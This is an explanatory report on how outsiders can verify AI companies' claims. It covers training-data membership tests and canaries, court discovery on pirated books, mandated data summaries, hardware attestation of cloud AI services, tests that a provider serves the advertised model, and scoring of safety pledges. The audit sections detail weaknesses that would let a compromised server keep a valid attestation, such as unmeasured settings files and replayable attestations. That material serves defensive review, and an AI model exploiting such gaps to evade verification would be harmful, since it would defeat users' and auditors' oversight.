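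Even if GPT-4o was trained on text from the books, the test can't show how OpenAI got it. Users may have pasted passages into ChatGPT. All of the books were also on LibGen, a site that distributes pirated books, and a company that took them from there could still describe its data as "publicly available". The study makes it fairly likely that GPT-4o was trained on paywalled O'Reilly text, but it falls well short of showing that OpenAI took the text from behind the paywall.

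### Planting a string that nobody else could have written

Authors and publishers can avoid the missing control group if they prepare before a crawler copies their pages. Zhang and colleagues recommend planting a canary, a random text whose later appearance reveals how someone used the data. The publisher generates 1,000 random strings in the same way, picks one at random, puts it on a web page and keeps the other 999 secret. After the company releases its model, the publisher computes the model's score for each string and ranks all 1,000 by score.

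Suppose the company never trained on the page. The model then has no information about which string won the draw, and each of the 1,000 was equally likely to be the planted one. Whichever string the model happens to score highest, the chance that it is the planted one is

P(first place | never used) = 1/1,000,

and the chance of a place in the top *k* is *k*/1,000. This is the false-positive rate that other membership tests lack, and it follows from the lottery alone. It holds even if the score is a poor measure of memory. A bad score only makes the test more likely to miss a string that the company did use.

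The probability that two independent canaries both rank first by chance is one in a million. But if 1,000 publishers each plant one, on average one canary will rank first by chance, so whoever collects the results also has to count the canaries that didn't.

The main practical weakness is that the test can miss strings the model was trained on. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted made-up sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect medium-length sentences that appeared 100 times, but they detected longer ones that appeared 1,000 times, with an AUROC of 75%. Developers routinely delete repeated text and gibberish before training, which would remove many canaries of the kind that work best. Computing the score also requires the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies, and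 many companies don't offer these for their closed models.

If a model ranks a canary string first, that proves the company trained on the string, but the string may have come from someone else's copy of the page. A publisher could narrow down the source by giving each crawler a different string. If only OAI-SearchBot had received a string and an OpenAI model later ranked it first, that would be strong evidence that pages collected for search had been used in training, which a publisher cannot learn from server logs.

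None of this helps with older works, such as a book published in 2015. For these, the closest outsiders can get to proof is a model that recites the work at length. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues estimated in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025) that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. It had memorised most other books far less, so a model's failure to recite a book is only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on it.

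### What court discovery revealed

During discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its employees under oath. Discovery in two copyright cases brought by authors established facts about training data that no test of a website or a model had.

Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* describes how Anthropic built a library of books. In early 2021, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from a similar site, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the pirated copies even after deciding not to train on some of them.

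A crawler test could not have detected the downloads from pirate sites, because they left no trace on any author's or publisher's server. Anthropic said in its model card for Claude 3 (2024) that its crawler follows robots.txt and does not access password-protected pages. That may have been entirely true, since nobody needs a crawler to download a library from a pirate site. Testing Claude could not have shown when the downloads happened, who made them, or whether the company stored files it never trained on.

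That last point mattered most in court. Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that this did not excuse keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled before trial. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a federal judge has since given final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement, which covers roughly 480,000 works at about $3,000 each.

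Meta named Books3 as a training source in its 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model. Discovery in *Kadrey v. Meta* later showed that Meta had also discussed paying publishers for licences, but dropped the idea and downloaded books from LibGen instead, after employees had raised the question with Mark Zuckerberg. In 2024 it downloaded more through Anna's Archive, which collects several pirate libraries. That same year, Meta said publicly that all of Llama 3's training data came from "publicly available sources". In the terms used for app privacy policies, that is a vague disclosure at best, and a reasonable reader would be unlikely to take it to include pirated books.

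The case also allows a rare comparison between the results of an output test and the data a developer actually used. Judge Vince Chhabria noted that even prompts designed to draw out training data got no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Someone with access only to the model might have wrongly concluded that Meta had not used them. Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025, mainly because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He stressed that he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful in general.

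Legal discovery is slow, and it reaches only companies that someone has sued with a plausible claim. The facts about Anthropic came out four years after the first downloads. Courts also let companies keep many of the documents secret, and a settlement ends the process.

### Summaries that the law now requires

California and the European Union now require developers to describe their training data even if no one sues them. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 and requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve items. The EU's AI Act requires a summary for every general-purpose model, using a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

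| Subject | California's AB 2013 | EU template | Can an outsider contradict the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Large public datasets by name, and the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content | Sometimes, in the EU |
| Amount | Number of data points, in general ranges | A broad band, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text | Hardly ever |
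| Crawlers | Whether collection is continuing, and over what period | The names and behaviour of the company's crawlers, and the period of collection | Yes, with server logs |
| Rights | Whether the data include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed data | Whether the company has licences, and how it respects opt-outs | Only in part |

The summary California requires contains very little that a tester can check. Nearly every model trained on the web has copyrighted text in its training data, so truthfully disclosing this doesn't distinguish one company from another. The law doesn't require a list of websites or books, so a developer can probably describe its sources as broadly as "publicly available web pages", which almost no evidence could prove wrong.

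The EU template is more useful to someone with a server log. If a company lists a newspaper's domain among its scraped sources, and the newspaper disallowed all of the company's crawlers throughout the collection period, it has a specific contradiction to pursue. Someone with a log can also find a crawler that the company left out of the template. A domain's absence from the list is much weaker evidence, because companies may leave out nine in ten of the domains they scrape.

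A developer could train on pirated books without naming the dataset they came from. The template requires a developer to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data. Books3 contains very roughly 25 billion tokens, which would be 0.25% of a collection of 10 trillion tokens from public datasets, so a developer could include it in a general description of its smaller sources. It would have to name a collection the size of LibGen only if the books exceeded the 3% threshold, and an outsider has no way to check whether they did.

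Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use the same powers to check a company's response to the template's question about whether it trained on its users' data. Outsiders can't determine this from a website's logs or a published summary.

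## Cloud AI services that prove which software they run

Tests of browser traffic can't show whether a company deletes a chat or trains on it, so users have to take its word for both. Apple, Meta and Google have built AI services that replace part of this trust with evidence. Hardware in the server identifies the software it has loaded, and outsiders can, in principle, examine that software to see whether it stores anything.

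### A deletion promise that a court suspended

OpenAI's promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days has an exception for legal reasons. In 2025, The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted records of ChatGPT's answers as evidence. On 13 May, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete. Wang had refused in January to order wholesale preservation, but OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep the deleted chats voluntarily.

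According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the chat-preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI says it never stores. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that, under the agreement that ended this duty, OpenAI continues to preserve data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

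OpenAI did not break its promise, because the exception covered a court order. But a chat that a user deleted in June 2025, expecting it to be gone in July, was still stored then.

Courts have since made OpenAI hand over logs as well as keep them. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order for 20 million logs with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million logs from before it began filtering out copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers asked for sanctions in July 2026, alleging among other things that OpenAI had deleted chat logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI rejects the accusations, 24matins' *La guerre du copyright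 entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports.

The order did not affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. Never storing data therefore protects customers better than promising to delete it later. But these customers still rely on OpenAI's word that it stores nothing. Attestation is meant to let them verify that claim.

### One request through Apple's Private Cloud Compute

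iPhones handle simple AI tasks themselves and send harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, a service that Apple announced in 2024. Apple promises to use the data only to answer the request, to delete it once the answer has gone out, and to keep it from everyone but the user, including Apple's own staff. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how outsiders are supposed to be able to check this.

The check starts with a hash of the software, which changes if anyone alters the program. An attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that contains the hash of the software it has loaded. Let *s* be the software on a server, *H* the hash function and *L* the set of hashes in a public log. The server's hardware vouches for the pair

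(*H*(*s*), *p*),

where *p* is a public encryption key whose matching private key never leaves that server. The phone encrypts its request with *p* only if the signature is valid and *H*(*s*) is in *L*. The hash and the key have to come together. Otherwise Apple could show the phone a genuine attestation from an honest server and then supply the key of a different one.

Suppose a user asks an iPhone to summarise a long document, and the phone needs a larger model.

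1. Before any of this happens, Apple has entered the hash of its current server software in the public log. It can add entries but cannot remove one without outsiders noticing.
2. When a server starts, its security chip lets it run only code that Apple has signed, and measures that code. The software has no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so Apple's engineers have no ordinary way to look inside.
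3. The phone asks for available servers. An outside company relays the message, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user. Apple's load balancer picks a few servers without knowing who is asking.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for the hash in the log. If a server fails, the phone does not send it the request.
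5. The phone encrypts the document so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it.
6. One server decrypts the document, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. Each server also generates new disk encryption keys whenever it restarts, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.
7. Researchers download the software, compute its hash, find it in the log and look for code that would keep or leak a document.

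Apple gives researchers a program that simulates one of these servers on a Mac and publishes some of the source code. It pays between $50,000 and $1 million for serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*.

The phone can check that the software's hash is in the log, but not that anyone has read the software. Apple publishes each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates are available, so for up to three months phones may send documents to software that no outsider has examined. If Apple logged a version that copied users' documents, the phones would accept it. Apple would then have to publish that version or leave a visible gap in its record, so the log works mainly as a deterrent.

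Apple also designs the chips, the phones and the software that does the checking. The security company Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Someone who suspects Apple of lying gains little from a statement signed with Apple's own key. Apple has an outside observer monitor the hardware checks, and Apple (2026) published an assurance report by Ernst & Young on its controls over setting up the servers. Both provide evidence about Apple's procedures, but users have to take that evidence on trust.

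In June 2026 Apple partly addressed this problem when it extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation there relies on at least two independent hardware vendors for components that could leak data if compromised, so one dishonest vendor could not fake it alone. Apple also keeps a public-style ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, which it says nobody can alter undetected. But it described the protections as still "gradually ramping" during a summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers continue to run in parallel.

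The service now does more than answer single questions. The revised contents list of Apple's security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, includes an agent that holds conversations and uses tools over a persistent connection, with "bounded cross-request state". This may be compatible with Apple's promise to keep nothing after a response, if Apple treats the whole conversation as one request. Researchers now have to check when the state is deleted, which was simpler when each request was independent.

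### How Meta and Google do it

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them. But to summarise a user's unread messages with a large model, the app has to send them to a server that can read them. Meta runs this service, Private Processing, in trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside. The service uses AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs.

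As in Apple's design, the phone checks the attestation and sends nothing if the check fails. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), Cloudflare keeps the log of hashes and signs each entry, so Meta can't secretly run a version it never logged. Meta releases the programs to "eligible researchers" but keeps the model's weights and system prompts (the standing instructions to the model) private and logs only their hashes.

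Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own chips for features on its Pixel phones. The phone encrypts data with a public key built into its software, and an internal Google service uses the matching private key only for servers whose attestations another internal system, Borg Prime, has checked and approved. The phone does not check the server's hash itself. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that only Google and auditors it gives internal access could verify whether anyone had tampered with the system.

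| | Apple | Meta (WhatsApp) | Google, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the attestation | The user's phone | The user's phone | Google's Borg Prime |
| Where the hashes appear | A public log | A log that Cloudflare maintains | A ledger that Google publishes |
| What outsiders can examine | Every production software image | Programs, if Meta accepts the researcher; no weights or prompts | Hashes, and more if Google grants access |
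| Whose hardware | Apple's, and since 2026 also NVIDIA's, Intel's and Google's | AMD's and NVIDIA's | Google's and AMD's |

Google describes its auditor's approval as a first step and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestations. Until then, users rely on Google and its auditors to make the comparison that an iPhone makes by itself.

### What the security reviewers found

Meta and Google each paid security companies to examine their designs and published the results. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on WhatsApp's system and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the company describes several ways in which privacy could have failed while the attestation remained valid:

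- The server loaded a settings file after the hardware had measured the software. A malicious Meta employee could have used the file to add code that copied messages elsewhere, and the hash would have stayed the same. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.
- The host machine supplied a description of the attached hardware that nobody measured. A false description could have given a fake device access to the protected memory. Meta now verifies the description during startup.
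- The attestation contained nothing tied to the current connection. Someone who broke into one server once could have replayed its attestation from a fake server anywhere in the world, for as long as they liked. The phone now sends a fresh random number, which the attestation has to include.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) also reports a failure to verify the GPU's attestation, even though the model processes the messages on the GPU. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It did not fix the other eight, which were minor, and explained why.

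A second company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing the same service. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reported 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. One of the fixed problems would have let an attacker keep using an old version of the software with known flaws, because the phone never checked how old the log's approval was. The reviewers concluded that users must still trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour into the closed-source parts, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or with Fastly, which relays the requests.

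Researchers also need to be able to build the same software image from the source code. Otherwise, they have no proof that the source they read produced the program with the logged hash, and they have to analyse the program itself, which is slower. Trail of Bits rated this problem severe, and in April 2026 it still described full reproducibility as a challenge for Meta.

NCC Group also reviewed Google's service over 100 person-days and reported 11 findings, none rated high. This is weak evidence that Google's service is safer than Meta's, because the review left out the AMD platform and the phone apps, and the reviewers relied on Google for some facts. For example, to check that crashing programs did not save users' data, they watched over a shared screen as Google's staff crashed three programs. They could not verify that user data never reached any other program.

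Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still extract their data. They consider this unavoidable because Google builds the chips. That is true of attacks through the hardware, but their practical example is a modified server that Borg Prime approves and that sends copies of user data elsewhere. In Apple's and Meta's systems, the user's phone would reject such a server unless its software was in the log, so Google could avoid this particular weakness by moving the check to the phone.

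### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows only that a chip, using a key its maker vouches for, reported loading software with a certain hash. With a public log and published software, outsiders can also tell which program that was, but not whether it keeps the company's promise. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation does not rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. Somebody has to read the code to look for them, and the WhatsApp reviews show how much two experienced teams can find in code that its developers thought was nearly ready.

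Attestation also covers only what happens inside the protected environment. When a WhatsApp user asks about recent news, the model can write up to five web searches of up to 100 characters each, and the server sends them unencrypted to Meta, which forwards them to a search engine. Each prompt can therefore result in up to 500 characters based on a private conversation leaving the protected environment. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the searches, shows the user their exact wording and lets the user turn them off. Meta says it designed the model and prompts to reveal as little as possible, but those are the two components it doesn't let researchers inspect.

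The phone app is another weak point because it determines whether the attestation is checked at all, and WhatsApp's source code is not public. Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed the code for Meta and confirmed that users control when the service runs. Anyone else would have to reverse-engineer the released app and repeat the work after updates.

The hardware can also have flaws. Google Cloud rents out machines with the same kinds of protection, and its *Release notes* list a vulnerability in Intel's technology in February 2026 and one in AMD's in April. Companies can usually fix such flaws with an update, and a phone can reject servers that haven't installed it.

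Vulnerabilities to physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025 several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections in AMD's and Intel's processors, in some cases well enough to produce false attestations. AMD and Intel replied that these products are not designed to withstand such attacks. That limit is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider to guard the servers, but it is less reassuring when checking an AI company's commitments, because the company being checked often owns the building where the servers are kept.

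Apple and Meta try to make physical attacks unrewarding. Neither company's load balancer can identify the user behind a request, so an attacker who controls one server can't direct a chosen person's requests to it. Meta also publishes the identities of the processors it uses, so a phone can reject a compromised machine that somebody runs elsewhere. These measures protect WhatsApp users from outsiders and from a lone employee, but they would do much less if Meta as a company decided to attack its own servers.

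### Which model is answering

The same hardware could show whether a provider serves the model it advertises, if the attestation included a hash of the model's weights. Any customer could download an open-weight model and compare its hash with the attested one. With a closed model, customers could only check whether the hash had changed over time, but that would be enough to test Anthropic's promise not to change the weights behind a model ID. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, already documents a service that runs on attested processors and GPUs, which Intel and NVIDIA services help verify.

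Most providers offer nothing of this kind, so customers have to test the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), whose audit flagged 11 of 31 Llama services, used a two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and asks whether the two sets could come from the same source. Let *k* be the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, measured by the number of positions at which they agree. With *x* and *x*′ drawn from the trusted copy, and *y* and *y*′ from the service, the test statistic estimates

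MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, so the terms cancel. A large value suggests that the models differ. The tester runs the same calculation on answers that all come from the trusted copy to see how large a value chance alone produces.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, watermarking and further training. That is good for such an inexpensive test, and a customer can repeat it.

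The test loses power quickly when a provider substitutes only some of the answers. If a share *q* of them comes from another model, the difference between the two distributions is *q* times what it would be under complete substitution, and MMD², which squares that difference, is *q*² times as large. Chance variation in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the tester needs about 1/*q*² times as many. Detecting a 10% substitution takes roughly 100 times as many answers as detecting a complete one.

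In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in practice when they tested several detection methods against quantized models, random substitution and providers that recognise benchmark questions. Methods that use only the text of the answers were poor at detecting subtle changes. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word worked better, but many providers don't reveal them. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments as a possible solution, though these would slow the service somewhat and providers would have to agree to adopt them.

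A customer of a closed model has no trusted copy of it, but can save answers from January and run the same test in June. A difference would show that something changed, though not whether the change was in the weights or the software around them.

### Attesting safety tests and training runs

Hardware that can prove which program handled a message can also prove which program tested a model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it for this purpose. Developers are reluctant to give auditors their weights, and auditors don't want developers to see test questions they could train on. In the proposed system, both sides send their material encrypted to a trusted execution environment. A program that both have inspected runs the tests there and produces a signed result, with hashes of the model, the questions and the program. If the company's public service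 later attests to the same model hash, users know that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

The researchers built a working prototype and used it to run standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The prototype ran in protected environments without GPUs, where large models run slowly, so each test cost much more than on normal AI hardware. WhatsApp already runs large models on protected GPUs, so speed is probably not a lasting obstacle.

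A bigger problem is that a signed result proves only that one run took place. A developer could test ten versions of a model, or run one test ten times, and publish the best score with a valid attestation. Logging every run before its result is known would expose this, provided the developer had no other way to run the tests. The most important safety tests also fit the design poorly, because some give the model tools and internet access for hours and others need people to judge the answers. An attestation also can't show whether managers acted on a bad result. Checking that takes someone inside the company, as METR had at Anthropic.

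*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check which data a model was trained on. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives them to a verifier, along with the training data and the order in which it was used. The verifier can then rerun the training from one saved copy to the next and check whether the result roughly matches the later one.

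Rerunning everything would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier reruns only a sample. If the developer divided training into 10,000 segments and falsified 1% of them, rerunning 300 random segments would find at least one false segment about 95% of the time. This would cost 3% of the original computing bill, or $3 million for a $100 million training run. The same sample would find a single falsified segment only 3% of the time, and one segment may be enough to hold a collection of pirated books or a planted backdoor.

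Choi and colleagues also found a check that takes less computation. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts that text unusually well. If the developer really used the data it claims for a segment, the next saved copy of the model should show this effect, which the verifier can measure without retraining. In experiments on small language models, their methods detected all the cheating strategies known from earlier research.

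The verifier has to see both the training data and the saved copies of the model, and few companies would give those to an outsider. Running the verifier's program in a trusted execution environment, as in the attestable audit, could keep both confidential. For frontier models, which train on many thousands of chips at once, this combination exists only as a design.

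## Scoring companies against voluntary safety pledges

Attesting a safety test or rerunning a training run requires the developer's cooperation. Researchers without it can still compare what each company has published with what it promised, and score the company on the result. The meaning of a score depends largely on how the researchers treat a company that has published nothing.

### Eight pledges, 30 indicators

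In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three co-authors scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments. Fifteen signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House did not define what would count as keeping any of the eight commitments, so the researchers turned excerpts from the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven per commitment. The commitment on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, became three indicators: whether the company does it internally, whether it brings in outside testers, and whether the tests cover all the risks listed in the text.

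Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. If each scorer passed about half the indicators, they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, which gives a moderate Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.5. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

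The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. On average, members scored 34 percentage points higher than the other companies. Only about 7 of those points came from the two information-sharing indicators that each member earned through its membership.

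The lowest average score was for the security of model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give this average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in the body of the paper. The difference matches two ways of scoring Palantir, which the researchers did not consider a frontier model developer. Counting its three inapplicable indicators as passes gives an average of 22.9%, and counting them as failures gives 16.7%.

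The researchers also gave most companies whose models don't produce audio or images a pass by default on the commitment to label such AI-generated content. These four passes helped make labelling the highest-scoring commitment, at 92.2%. Without them, Anthropic's overall score would fall from 80% to 77%, and Cohere's from 43% to 35%.

### One indicator from pledge to score

The companies promised to establish a "robust insider threat detection program" to protect unreleased model weights. The preprint of the White House study, which lists the evidence for each score, uses the criterion that a company implements an insider threat detection program for its models or AI services. The criterion omits the word "robust", presumably because no outsider could judge it.

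Anthropic passed because a document describing its security standard indicated that it had an insider risk program. It was the only company to pass based on such evidence. Google failed because it had not clearly indicated that it had a program covering its Gemini models, and Amazon failed because it had published nothing specific to its Nova models.

OpenAI failed too. The researchers wrote "No evidence found" and, next to it, cited a 2024 news article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The headline suggests that OpenAI was at least building such a program, but companies could not earn a point from news reports. Anthropic passed on the basis of a statement that a program exists, and nobody checked whether that program would catch anyone.

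Similar statements could also lead to different results. Google passed the item on limiting access to model weights because it restricts access to personnel who need it. Cohere made a comparable statement but failed because it referred to cloud infrastructure and "other sensitive tools" rather than weights.

### When silence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the others and still score zero on them. They defend scoring only what companies disclose because the pledges were public, the companies had spoken in favour of transparency, and a company controls its own score by deciding what to disclose. They accept that too much detail about security could help a thief. But each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company, which they take as a sign that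 others could say more without harm.

That is a good argument for publishing more, but it doesn't show that the silent companies broke their promises. Only the seven indicators on public reporting cover promises to publish. For the other 23, the score measures whether a company has described its conduct.

Two hypothetical companies, Aster and Birch, made the same promise about model weights. Aster fears that any description of its defences would help attackers, so it publishes nothing about them. Birch published a detailed security page but has since closed its insider-threat program to save money, and half its staff can download the weights.

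| Promise | Aster does it | Aster's score | Birch does it | Birch's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store weights in a secure environment | Yes | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Run an insider threat program | Yes | 0 | No | 1 |
| Limit access to staff who need it | Yes | 0 | No | 1 |
| Total | 3 of 3 | 0% | 1 of 3 | 100% |

If Birch and Aster were equal on everything else, Birch would finish ten percentage points ahead overall. The true share of promises that companies kept could be higher or lower than the study's average of 53.3%, because the scoring can miss both kept promises and broken ones.

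Rewarding disclosure is still useful. Birch has made specific statements that an auditor or a former employee could contradict, as a developer does when it fills in a privacy label, while Aster has given them nothing to test. But the scoring itself would not expose Birch. The researchers even gave credit where they knew of conflicting conduct. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

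### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

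| Company | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C is consistent with how it graded the other companies, since it also rounded Anthropic's 2.66 down.

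The survey asked for information that companies rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing policies and financial ties to outside testers. The five companies that answered took the top five places. Answering probably raised their scores, because it is one of the 37 indicators and the answers gave reviewers more to credit. But the effect may be small. Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not, and companies with more safety work to describe may be more willing to reply.

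Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute also used news reports and the results of independent safety benchmarks, which brings its grades closer to what companies actually do. For example, reviewers marked Meta down for suppressing dissent, even though they considered its whistleblowing policy reasonable. The institute left out practices for which it could find too little public evidence, including spending on the security of model weights, where the White House study had recorded failures. This avoids punishing a company like Aster, but it also lets a company neglect weight security without losing marks. For the practices it does grade, the institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

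The grades are also hard to reproduce, because the reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, which a company can decline to do without breaking any promise.

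Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users decide how to deploy them and can add their own safety controls. The objection has some force for particular indicators, such as the one for whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training. A developer can hardly do that once it has released the weights. But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral came last. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open models and scored higher, and a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or answer a survey.

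### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

An index meant to measure disclosure avoids the problem of Aster and Birch, as long as nobody reads it as a measure of safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

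The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies cut back their disclosures, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and assessed a different set of companies. Most of the companies scored in both years did lose points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. Better evidence of a cutback is a company no longer disclosing something it disclosed before. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

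A company's effort also affects its score. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own transparency reports, and the index team compiled reports for the other six. The three highest scorers all wrote their own, while the team compiled the reports for the three lowest. A company that writes its own report can publish new information in it, so part of the difference in scores is real transparency, but the rest may come from knowing what the scorers want.

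### Pledges rewritten before they bind

All these scores take a pledge's wording as given, but companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Three of these changes are easy to date:

- In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it replaced this with a conditional plan to consider a delay, which depends partly on its competitors. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe.
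- In December 2023, OpenAI said it would deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Its reason was that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did. It promised to announce any adjustment publicly.
- In May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model neared a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold or take additional precautions. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because society would be protected only if they all did.

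The three companies give essentially the same reason, that a pause by one developer may achieve little if its competitors carry on. This concern is reasonable, but it applied equally when they made the pledges, and a promise to stop matters most when competitors are not stopping. One of the institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

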